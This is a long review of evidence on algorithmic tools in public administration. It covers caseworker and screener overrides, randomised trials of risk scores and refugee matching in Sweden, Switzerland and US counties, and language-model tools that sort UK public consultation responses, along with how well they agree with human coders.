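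An algorithm that predicts only who will find work without help will recommend the course for Anna. Following it would produce the most jobs only if people with better prospects always benefited less from help, which is unlikely. A caseworker who sends Björn instead may therefore be overriding a correct prediction for a good reason. A caseworker who thinks help should go to those who need it most also has a good reason to choose Anna.

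*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) examined when caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service followed or overrode an algorithm. The service aims both to raise employment and to give priority to people at high risk. Its algorithm used 26 facts to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months, and recommended either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so they reached caseworkers more or less at random. The study covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers saw the algorithm's recommendation but not its score, and overrode the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases.

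Rambjer used Angelova and colleagues' method to test whether caseworkers directed help to those at greatest risk. The outcome was the share of people left to search on their own who found full-time work within six months, which should be higher when caseworkers are good at recognising who can manage without help. Caseworkers' share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if they had followed the algorithm and given the same number of people a programme. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the algorithm, although on average they did about half a percentage point better than random selection.

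The service had already made its algorithm less accurate by adding a policy. From September 2022 it used a cut-off that rose after about six months of unemployment, which made people who had been out of work for longer more likely to get a programme and left less help for newly unemployed people with poor prospects. If the service had ranked everyone by the original score, only about 5 per cent of caseworkers would have done better than the algorithm.

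Caseworkers may have done worse than the algorithm because they predicted badly or because they had a different aim. Their recorded reasons suggest that bad prediction is not the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they chose independent search for a jobseeker the algorithm had recommended for job search assistance. In 502 cases the reason was that the jobseeker was likely to find work soon, and these people found work at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Rambjer's estimate for jobseekers in general. In another 195 cases the jobseeker had declined the programme, and the rate was 32 points lower. Caseworkers in the second group may have been reluctant to force a programme on people who did not want it, which is an understandable aim but not one the algorithm was built to serve.

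Jobseekers may also know things about their prospects that neither the caseworker nor the model does. *Predicting re-employment* (2023), which used German data, found that jobseekers' estimates sometimes contained information that a machine learning model had missed, as did caseworkers' estimates to a lesser extent.

Rambjer found that Swedish caseworkers' overrides, at the average rate, reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points compared with always following the algorithm. If the caseworkers had been choosing people like Björn, their overrides should have raised employment overall. The difference after a year was smaller and not statistically significant, and Rambjer had one-year data for fewer than half of the jobseekers. Training can take more than a year to improve job prospects, and people on a course have less time to look for work, so later benefits remain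 possible.

Caseworkers also changed how the service divided its help between immigrants and natives. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of natives. Immigrants had poorer prospects on average, but Rambjer concludes that this did not justify so large a gap and that the algorithm was biased in their favour. Caseworkers gave programmes to 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives, which removed most of the gap. Their overrides made access fairer by Rambjer's measure, but they reduced natives' employment within six months and had no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

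That measure may exaggerate the algorithm's bias. It compares each group's share of programme places with the group's average chance of finding work, but the algorithm recommended programmes only for the roughly one-tenth of jobseekers it ranked lowest. Two groups with modestly different averages can differ greatly in how many of their members rank that low.

### Allegheny County's child-protection hotline

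Earlier studies from Allegheny County give a more favourable picture of officials' overrides. They use data from 2015 to 2018 and cover the first years of the county's risk-scoring tool. Hotline screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether somebody will report the child again, and shows the screener the family's highest score on a scale from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

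After the tool's launch in August 2016, a technical fault caused it to read some facts in the county's records as zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of cases in which the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

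De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners caught these errors because they could still hear the call and look up the county's records themselves. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff may not do as well, but the study could not test this. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child-abuse hotline screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to look for ways to preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce an algorithm.

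The screeners' success is consistent with the results for bail judges. The screeners were making up for faulty data, and their overrides brought decisions closer to what the algorithm would have recommended if it had worked properly. The judges were overriding an algorithm that did work, which moved decisions further from its ranking. Officials may therefore be a good safeguard against malfunctions and still make worse predictions than a working algorithm.

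Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined what would have happened at the same hotline if the county had investigated every child with a high score. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in an *Extended Analysis*. Following the algorithm would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of the reported Black children and 50.0 per cent of the reported white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points.

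Unlike the bail study, this comparison does not hold the rate of investigation constant. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating 58 per cent of children, while screeners sent investigators to fewer than half. A stricter cut-off would have narrowed the algorithm's gap, but probably not enough to match the screeners'. According to the corrected figures, investigating only children whose scores required a supervisor's approval to close the case would have covered 26 per cent of children and left a gap of 11.7 points.

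The screeners reduced the disparity that the algorithm alone would have produced, but the result was not much smaller than the 7.8-point gap from before the county introduced the tool. Most of the workers the researchers spoke to were not trying to change the disparity. According to GroupLens' article of the same title (2022), they described the reduction as a side effect of judging each case as a whole. One worker looked at a parent's criminal record only for evidence of drug abuse, and thought a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant.

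Correcting the data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the first analysis the algorithm alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners who used it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think they cannot tell from their data which is better. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts, so these outcomes are a poor test of whether the screener was right to investigate.

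### Should agencies automate these decisions?

Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. The argument is strong there because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, and the court records both missed hearings and new arrests. Some judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings, but 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

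Few agencies have such a clear and easily measured aim. A child-protection screener has to consider what the caller said, whether investigators have visited recently and how many visits the agency can make, as well as the predicted risk. Stapleton and colleagues say that testing screeners against the tool's own predictions is like judging a player at a game they are not playing. In Sweden, a caseworker who respects a jobseeker's refusal will look worse on Rambjer's measures whether or not the agency approves. An agency has to decide whether it shares the aim behind such overrides before it treats them as errors.

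The comparisons also depend on the algorithm continuing to work as it did during the study. The Swedish service replaced its algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly. By the service's own figures, it had classified 68 per cent of jobseekers correctly, compared with 57 per cent expected from random classification. The American city stopped using its tool in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the interviews the tool depended on. If Allegheny County had automated its hotline, it would have acted on every wrong score until somebody found the fault. An agency that automates loses the protection of officials' overrides, and a study carried out while the system is working well will not measure that loss.

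An automated decision would still depend on the people who enter the facts. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process in the United States, many of them officers who calculate defendants' risk scores. In Virginia, a defendant who works at least 20 hours a week counts as employed. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the point was how people spend their time. Other officers adjusted facts or recommendations before a judge saw them, sometimes without leaving a record. If a court automated the judge's decision, these officers would have more power over the outcome, and nobody would review their work at the hearing.

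Findings about bail judges may also not apply to other officials, because bail judges learn so little about the people before them. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A health professional who talks to a PIP claimant about dressing and cooking has far more chance to learn something that is not in the file. But the Swedish caseworkers also talked to the people they decided about, and most still did worse than the algorithm. A single remote meeting may not be enough, and none of these studies tests officials who have known a family or a claimant for years.

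An agency could keep some of the benefit of overrides while limiting officials' freedom to make them. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that the better judges use, and teaching other judges to concentrate on it. Based on the Swedish records, an agency could also allow overrides only for certain reasons. The caseworkers' most common reason for choosing independent search over job search assistance was that the jobseeker already had some work or would soon start a job. These people found full-time work at a rate 23.5 percentage points above Rambjer's estimate for jobseekers in general. This information is especially useful because the algorithm does not have it and a supervisor can check it by telephone.

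## Officials with an algorithm compared with officials alone

An official who predicts less well than an algorithm may still decide better with its help than without it. To test this, an agency can choose at random which cases or which officials get the tool, and compare the outcomes for the people concerned. Few agencies have done this with live cases, and those that have got quite different results. The trials mostly measure the effect of offering officials a tool, whether or not they use it. This measure is useful to an agency because it can buy software more easily than it can get staff to consider what the software produces.

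### Refugee placement in Switzerland

Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons roughly in proportion to population. Officers at the State Secretariat for Migration normally assign refugees to cantons based on their files, without meeting them, and can consider their preferences only in narrow cases such as close family ties. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool called GeoMatch could help more refugees find work by recommending cantons for them.

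For each canton, GeoMatch uses a model trained on earlier arrivals to estimate what share of the next three years an adult would spend in work. The model uses only a few facts, such as age, gender, nationality, native language and household size, because the government's register does not record education or work experience. An optimisation procedure then recommends a canton to maximise total employment within quotas for each canton and for several groups of nationalities.

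Because of the quotas, the procedure may not recommend the best canton for each person. Suppose Zurich and Vaud each have one place left. The model predicts that Amir would work in 30 per cent of months in Zurich and 28 per cent in Vaud, and that Leyla would work in 26 per cent in Zurich and 14 per cent in Vaud. If Amir gets the Zurich place, their predicted average is 22 per cent, but if Leyla gets it, the average is 27 per cent. The procedure therefore recommends Zurich for Leyla and Vaud for Amir. Real cases arrive one at a time, so GeoMatch also simulates future arrivals and tries to keep scarce places for the people likely to need them most.

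Between January 2020 and June 2023, a random half of eligible cases (each a person or family whom the officers place together) received GeoMatch's recommendation. The other half received a canton drawn at random from the available places. The two halves had separate but identical quotas, so any gain from GeoMatch had to come from choosing better who went where, rather than from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

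For both groups, the officers saw a canton on the same screen and did not know how the software had chosen it. They could override the choice, but followed it in about 97 per cent of cases in each group. When they did override it, they often cited family ties or medical needs.

The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records. Refugees in the control group worked in 22.3 per cent of months over three years, and GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or a little under one extra month. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true gain could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. The gap grew with time. After 36 months, 47.7 per cent of control cases had an adult in work, and GeoMatch added 5.2 points (interval 1.1 to 9.2). This later result looks stronger, but the analysis plan did not specify the measure.

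The trial detected no gain for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but those placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic made earlier data a poor guide to who would find work where. They had warned of this in their plan, and GeoMatch's ranking of its preferred cantons did predict employment better for the later arrivals. But they had not planned to compare the years this way, so the 3.9-point estimate is less reliable than the overall one.

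The trial compared GeoMatch with a random choice of canton within the quotas. That is close to the ordinary Swiss procedure for these cases, which does not try to match refugees to jobs, so GeoMatch did not displace anyone's expert judgement about where a refugee would do well. The officers also followed random recommendations as readily as optimised ones, which suggests that they had little information for telling a good match from a bad one. The trial shows that matching by algorithm probably beats a lottery within quotas, but it did not test the algorithm against officers who had interviewed each refugee about their trade and languages, and they might be much harder to beat.

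Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve public decisions when they support officials instead of replacing them. Their trial does not show that officers were needed, because every group had them. Officers overrode the tool so rarely that a program that placed people automatically, and referred only family and medical cases to a person, would probably have had much the same effect on employment.

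If the gain is real, it is cheap. The researchers estimate running costs of 50 Swiss francs per adult and a net benefit to public finances of about 1,300 francs, excluding the cost of developing the tool. Several of them built GeoMatch, but the employment data came from government registers and the Swiss authorities did not pay them.

### Child protection in Colorado

Child-protection workers know far more about their cases than the Swiss placement officers do about theirs. *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 per cent of them.

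The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's risk of being removed to foster care within two years. For the rest, the same screen showed no score. Teams did not have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. It summarised the family's history, nearly all of which the workers could look up anyway. It did not reflect the new allegation.

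Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which are a better test than the agency's own files because those files partly reflect staff decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. With the tool available, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance). An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 29 per cent. The trial found no clear effect on repeat reports or on removals from home, although it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

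Workers achieved this without investigating more families or investigating children with high scores more often, so they seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the tool was available. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, and nobody investigated these children after the first report, so the teams had probably become better at recognising who could safely be left alone. With the tool, investigators also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it.

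A high score may be a poor reason to investigate. A family with a long record may have had a visit last month, and the new report may add nothing. Among the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had been investigated in the previous year. Another family may have a modest score but need investigating because a new partner has just moved in. If the score sums up the family's history, the team can spend its few minutes on what has changed.

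The teams' notes fit this explanation. Teams with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". The reduction in harm was concentrated in difficult cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But words in meeting notes are weak evidence of how people reasoned. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score may have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

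The fall in injuries is surprisingly large for a change in who gets investigated. If the tool was available for half the children, 0.034 fewer admissions per child comes to about 80 fewer in total. The teams investigated about 700 of these children. Even if the tool changed which child they chose in half of those investigations, each change would have had to prevent about 0.23 admissions, more than the average child in the control group had. This is possible, because children in real danger have far more admissions than average, but the true effect may well be smaller than 21 per cent.

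The results on race need even more caution. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The newest version of the paper also corrects an earlier finding that the tool significantly reduced differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others. That finding came from an error in using a statistical program. The estimates still point to smaller differences, but chance could explain the reduction.

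Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the tool did slightly better than this, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence against requiring workers to investigate children with the very highest scores is a little stronger. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above it with the tool. Workers with the tool were therefore already finding most of the children whom such a rule would have protected.

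### Child protection in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial tested how seeing a risk score alongside the usual case records affected supervisors' decisions about which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

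Fewer reports are a good sign but weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care has left the home that a teacher might otherwise have reported. The rise in placements is even harder to judge, because removing a child can prevent serious harm or break up a family that could have coped with help. The rise may also make the model look more accurate than it is, as in Allegheny County, because the software predicts placement outside the home within a year, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*.

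Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Critics have often predicted that such tools would widen them. The finding is evidence against that prediction, but only weak evidence if the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a harmful increase. Even if the score did not widen the disparities, they may already have been unfair.

The trial does not support every use of the same software. LehighValleyNews.com describes an earlier arrangement in which supervisors used the score to check reports that front-line screeners had already rejected. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file. A low score replaced a second human review, whereas supervisors in the trial had the score in addition to the records.

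### Tools that officials mostly set aside

Other trials found that officials hardly changed their decisions. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested a bail risk assessment with one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, the judge received scores for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest, a warning about violence where it applied, and a recommendation. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. They found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, most judges did worse than the algorithm. Because the Dane County trial involved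 only one judge, it is unclear how far the result reflects the tool and how far it reflects the judge.

An older Swiss trial, by Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner (2009), gave a random half of the caseworkers in several employment offices a system for choosing between programmes for jobseekers. Unlike the Swedish algorithm, it predicted how each person would fare in each programme and recommended the best one. But the caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the system, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether the recommendations were good. Caseworkers in Fribourg, by contrast, later changed whom they met after seeing a much cruder prediction. Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow a system like the one they tested.

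Researchers rarely hear why staff disregard a tool, but Douglas County, also in Colorado, let them record its meetings. The county began a year-long randomised trial of a child-protection score in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams that had the score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and discussed again whether the cuts might have been scratches.

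Teams usually accepted a score that matched their view and explained away one that did not. Some of the explanations were sound. Workers knew if the person making the report was in the middle of a divorce, or if a social worker was already seeing the family, and the score did not account for the new allegation. Other explanations were guesses about how the model worked, because nobody had trained the teams in the technical details.

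Scores in the middle of the range especially frustrated workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of placement for each score, but the teams talked only about the score. The chance was under 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. A probability might have helped them more, though they would still have had to decide how much risk justified a visit. The workers knew researchers were recording them. The recordings come from soon after the tool's introduction, so the workers' habits may have changed since.

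### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to what officials were doing before. In Switzerland nobody was trying to predict where refugees would find work, and no officer could keep track of thousands of possible matches under the quotas. Even a model with very little information could improve on that. Judges and child-protection teams already try to assess risk, so a score has to add something to their judgement.

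Private information also matters, but its effect varies. In Douglas County, it gave teams a reason to dismiss the score. In the other Colorado county, the score seems to have left teams more time to think about facts that the model lacked. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping the tool simple and telling workers clearly what it left out helped, because workers then knew what they still had to assess.

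The timing of the score may help explain the contrast between these two counties. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached an initial view. In the other county, someone normally read out the score after the allegation and before the team decided. People who have already agreed on an answer may look for reasons to keep it. The counties differ in other ways, and no trial has tested this explanation, but an agency could test it cheaply by randomly varying when teams see the score.

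Compliance, meaning how often officials do what a tool recommends, limits what its recommendations can achieve. If a better programme raises a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, but the system changes the caseworker's choice for only 3 per cent of jobseekers, average employment will rise by 0.3 points. That is too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect, so an agency might wrongly conclude that the recommendations were useless. Raising compliance is not always necessary, however, because the Colorado teams apparently improved their decisions without matching the score more closely.

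### What changes with repeated use

Officials may use a tool differently in their second year than in their first week, because they have come to trust it too much, grown tired of its warnings, or learned when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

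They define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose screeners who have never had a tool decide correctly in 70 per cent of cases, and in 76 per cent when they first use it. After a year they check it less carefully, and the figure falls to 73 per cent. If the agency then takes the tool away, they decide correctly in only 66 per cent of cases, because they are out of practice. The immediate effect is 76 − 70, or 6 percentage points. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the tool, is 73 − 76, or −3 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, 3 points, which is what the agency gains by keeping the tool in use. The skilling effect is the change in the screeners' unaided accuracy, 66 − 70, or −4 points.

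A trial that assigns the tool to random cases can badly misestimate the global effect, because the same officials handle both groups. After a while, the control cases show how officials used to the tool decide without it. In the example, the trial might show a gain of 7 points, from 66 to 73 per cent, which is more than twice the true gain. If the screeners had instead learned from the tool and applied what they learned to their other cases, the trial would have understated the gain.

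This problem could affect the Colorado trial, which assigned families to the two groups while the same workers decided about both. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm during the first three quarters of the trial and none in the last, when there was less time left to observe hospital visits. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out either learning or growing dependence. The test with the Wisconsin judge was open to the same problem. Imai and colleagues found no sign that earlier cases influenced later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that their check may have had too little data to detect such an influence. The Swiss refugee trial is less vulnerable because officers never knew when they were seeing GeoMatch's recommendation. For the same reason, it cannot show how they would treat a recommendation they knew came from an algorithm.

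A longer study suggests that early results may not last. In a large county in the western United States, child-protection teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Teams with the score accepted fewer low-risk reports for investigation and sent more of the accepted cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects were small and faded after the early months. Workers may have stopped paying attention to the score, which would mean that the tool had failed, or they may have learned from it and begun to decide differently in the afternoons as well. Either explanation is consistent with a shrinking gap between mornings and afternoons. The sessions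 were also not randomly assigned.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning officials instead of cases. Some officials would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on staggered dates. The design needs a good number of officials and a tool that stays the same throughout. Staggered starts should be easy to arrange, since agencies often introduce software office by office. Managers will be more reluctant to take away a tool that seems to be working, but they have to take it away from some staff to measure how well those staff still decide without it.

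## Language models in policy analysis and drafting

The trials so far concerned decisions about individual people, such as where a refugee should live. Policy staff work out what the rule for everybody should be, mostly by reading and writing. Language models can now do part of almost every task in this work, though the evidence is much better for sorting public comments than for anything else.

### From question to draft

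Suppose a ministry is considering whether to license people who give cosmetic injections. An official first has to frame the problem, which might be dirty premises, untrained staff or misleading advertising. A language model can list a dozen framings in seconds. The official no longer has to think of them, and may not notice if the most useful one is missing.

The official then looks for evidence. A model can search for studies of injuries and summarise them on a page. An official who reads only that page may not learn that most of the studies came from hospitals, which treat the worst cases. When the public sends in comments, a model can sort them into themes, and the official sees counts and a few quotations instead of the comments.

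A model can also produce a table comparing the options. Someone still has to decide how many injuries would justify putting a small salon out of business, but if the model fills in the scores, its table can settle that question before anyone has debated it. In the last stage, drafting, officials often discover that an argument doesn't work when they try to write it down, and they may miss the gap if they edit a model's fluent draft instead.

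### How Consult sorts responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Usually a team reads some of the responses, agrees on a list of themes, then reads every response and tags it with the themes it mentions. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, this can take months and cost up to £100,000. The Incubator, a technical team inside government, built a tool called Consult to automate most of this analysis.

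According to a public record from DSIT, the department responsible for the tool, a language model labels each response as for or against the proposal and extracts topics from batches of responses. It then merges similar topics and rewords them in neutral terms. Officials can edit the resulting list of themes. The model then goes through the responses again, tags each with the themes that apply, and gives a reason.

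The neutral wording can group opposing views together, so "beauticians are dangerous" and "beauticians are perfectly safe" might both end up under "practitioner safety". Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures and found that officials sometimes tagged a response "Other" because they wanted somewhere to put negative views.

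The Scottish officials also reshaped the list for their own purposes. Consult had proposed a single theme for all the characteristics protected by equality law, and the officials split it into one theme for each. They found this work tiring, partly because they could not change the list later. Afterwards they thought they should have trusted the model's themes more, since its original long list had covered most of the responses they tagged "Other".

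### Measuring agreement

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's tags that the human coder also chose, and recall is the share of the human's tags that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an official tags a response with cost, safety and access, and the tool finds only cost and safety, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

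The largest test, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support. A total of 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to the consultation's 17 questions. In one phase, pairs of reviewers checked the same responses, and their final tags were identical 65 per cent of the time (F1 of 0.710). In a later phase, a single reviewer checked each response and left Consult's tags unchanged 73 per cent of the time (F1 of 0.816). The evaluation concludes that people agreed with Consult more than with each other.

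That comparison favours Consult because the reviewers were editing its tags rather than tagging responses from scratch. If two reviewers each changed the tags on a random 27 per cent of responses, each would agree with Consult 73 per cent of the time. But they would both leave the same response unchanged only 53 per cent of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and even if they made identical changes whenever they both changed one, they would agree with each other on at most 61 per cent. Random edits would therefore make Consult agree with each reviewer more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. The real reviewers' edits were probably not random, since they agreed with each other more often than this, but the result cannot show that Consult sorts responses as well as a person working alone. The policy team had also given more feedback on the themes between the two phases.

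The same evaluation also shows how much the score can depend on the method. For responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, then 0.86 against a single reviewer in the second. The themes may have improved, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw on the screen.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested the department's own tool against two groups of people. One group tagged consultation responses without seeing the tool's answers, and the other corrected those answers. The evaluation warns that the second group may have anchored on the answers they were shown.

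| Test | Coders saw the tool's tags first | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish Government | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.816 |
| Transport tool, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, 7 other questions | Yes | 0.93 |

Anchoring may not explain the whole gap between 0.75 and 0.93, because the questions differed. The fairest of these figures is 0.75, which is respectable, since people who code text often disagree and a perfect score cannot be expected. In a small early test of Consult that DSIT describes, the tool chose the same themes as a senior policy adviser 62 per cent of the time. Two other advisers matched the senior adviser 70 to 73 per cent of the time but agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time.

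Even a very high score would show only that the tool applies a list of themes much as people do, not that the list is right. Without human help, the transport tool found 124 of the 165 themes that researchers had identified. In the Scottish test, reviewers used "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times, so Consult's labels rarely indicated that a theme was missing.

An average also gives little information about the single response that matters most. Three thousand people may write that licences will cost too much, while one pharmacist points out that the draft definition of an injection would cover flu jabs. The transport tool searches separately for such rare but important points.

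Counts can matter too. Makinson and colleagues report that reviewers' corrections barely affected the ranking of themes, yet on the question they use as an illustration, the corrections swapped the top two. Consult had put one theme ahead by 318 responses to 277, and the reviewers put the other ahead by 329 to 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have heard a different answer. (Neither answer measures public opinion, because people choose whether to respond.)

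### Time saved

Reviewers in the Work and Pensions test took a median of 19 seconds to check a response. The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per response, they could check roughly 3,400 responses in that time. Most of the saving therefore comes from responses that nobody checks, although the water team read stakeholders' submissions in detail.

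The same announcement projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year. The Department for Transport's estimate that its tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation is also partly guesswork, because it rests on rough costs and researchers' experience of manual coding. Even so, government use of these tools is almost certainly growing. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that the department has rolled out its tools, and Consult has helped with 38 live consultations. *Consult* (2026), the government's sign-up page, offers departments a waiting list until a full launch in 2027.

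### Who decides what the themes are

Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, argue that sorting is already part of deciding, contrary to the usual defence that these tools only sort and officials still decide. They analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways, using five human experts, a statistical model that groups words, a chatbot following a written protocol, and a script that sent each document to a language model.

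The script produced 57 overlapping themes, and the researchers had to write criteria for merging them to reduce them to nine, even though this method had looked the most automatic. In their view, whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. A better model would not remove this choice. If the criteria merge "cost to salons" with "cost to customers", a minister will not see that salons and customers want opposite things. The human experts also noticed unstated assumptions in the documents that the models missed.

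A good reply is that analysts without a model make the same choices after reading less. The Department for Transport's guidance suggests building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and for very large consultations some teams analyse only a sample. Tired people also skip things. In the early Consult test, human coders made procedural errors, such as missing part of a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases. Even *Soul of a new machine*, an article very critical of self-learning algorithms in government, concedes that officials have always forced messy cases into categories.

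Officials already used judgement when they analysed consultation responses by hand, but a model's judgement can still do harm. When six analysts each read a share of the responses, their blind spots differ and they may disagree about how to classify them. A single model applies one reading to every response, and ten departments may use the same model. However, an agency can keep the instructions it gave the model, whereas it can't recover what an analyst was thinking while skimming. Turobov and Coyle want each piece of analysis to have a written protocol, with a quotation supporting every label. Members of the public reached a similar view in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). Of 144 people who discussed Consult in small groups, 67 per cent thought it would improve consultations and 85 per cent called human oversight necessary. The report advises agencies to record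 how they chose the themes.

It is uncertain how much oversight language models will get. A government statement in BetaNews' *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses* said that major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reviewing every response. The Consultation Institute objects that decision-makers cannot conscientiously consider what people said if a faulty summary left it out. The same is true of a faulty human summary, so the objection applies to any unchecked summary.

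### General assistants

Many officials use language models through a general assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises inside ordinary office software. The evidence on these assistants is mainly self-reported. In the largest British trial, 20,000 civil servants had Copilot for the last three months of 2024, and the Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users thought it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. In an Australian trial of about 7,600 staff earlier in 2024, participants estimated savings of up to an hour on tasks such as summarising and first drafts. The Department for Work and Pensions published a better-designed study in 2026, which compared users with similar staff who had no licence. The saving was 19 minutes a day, though this figure still relied on staff's own estimates.

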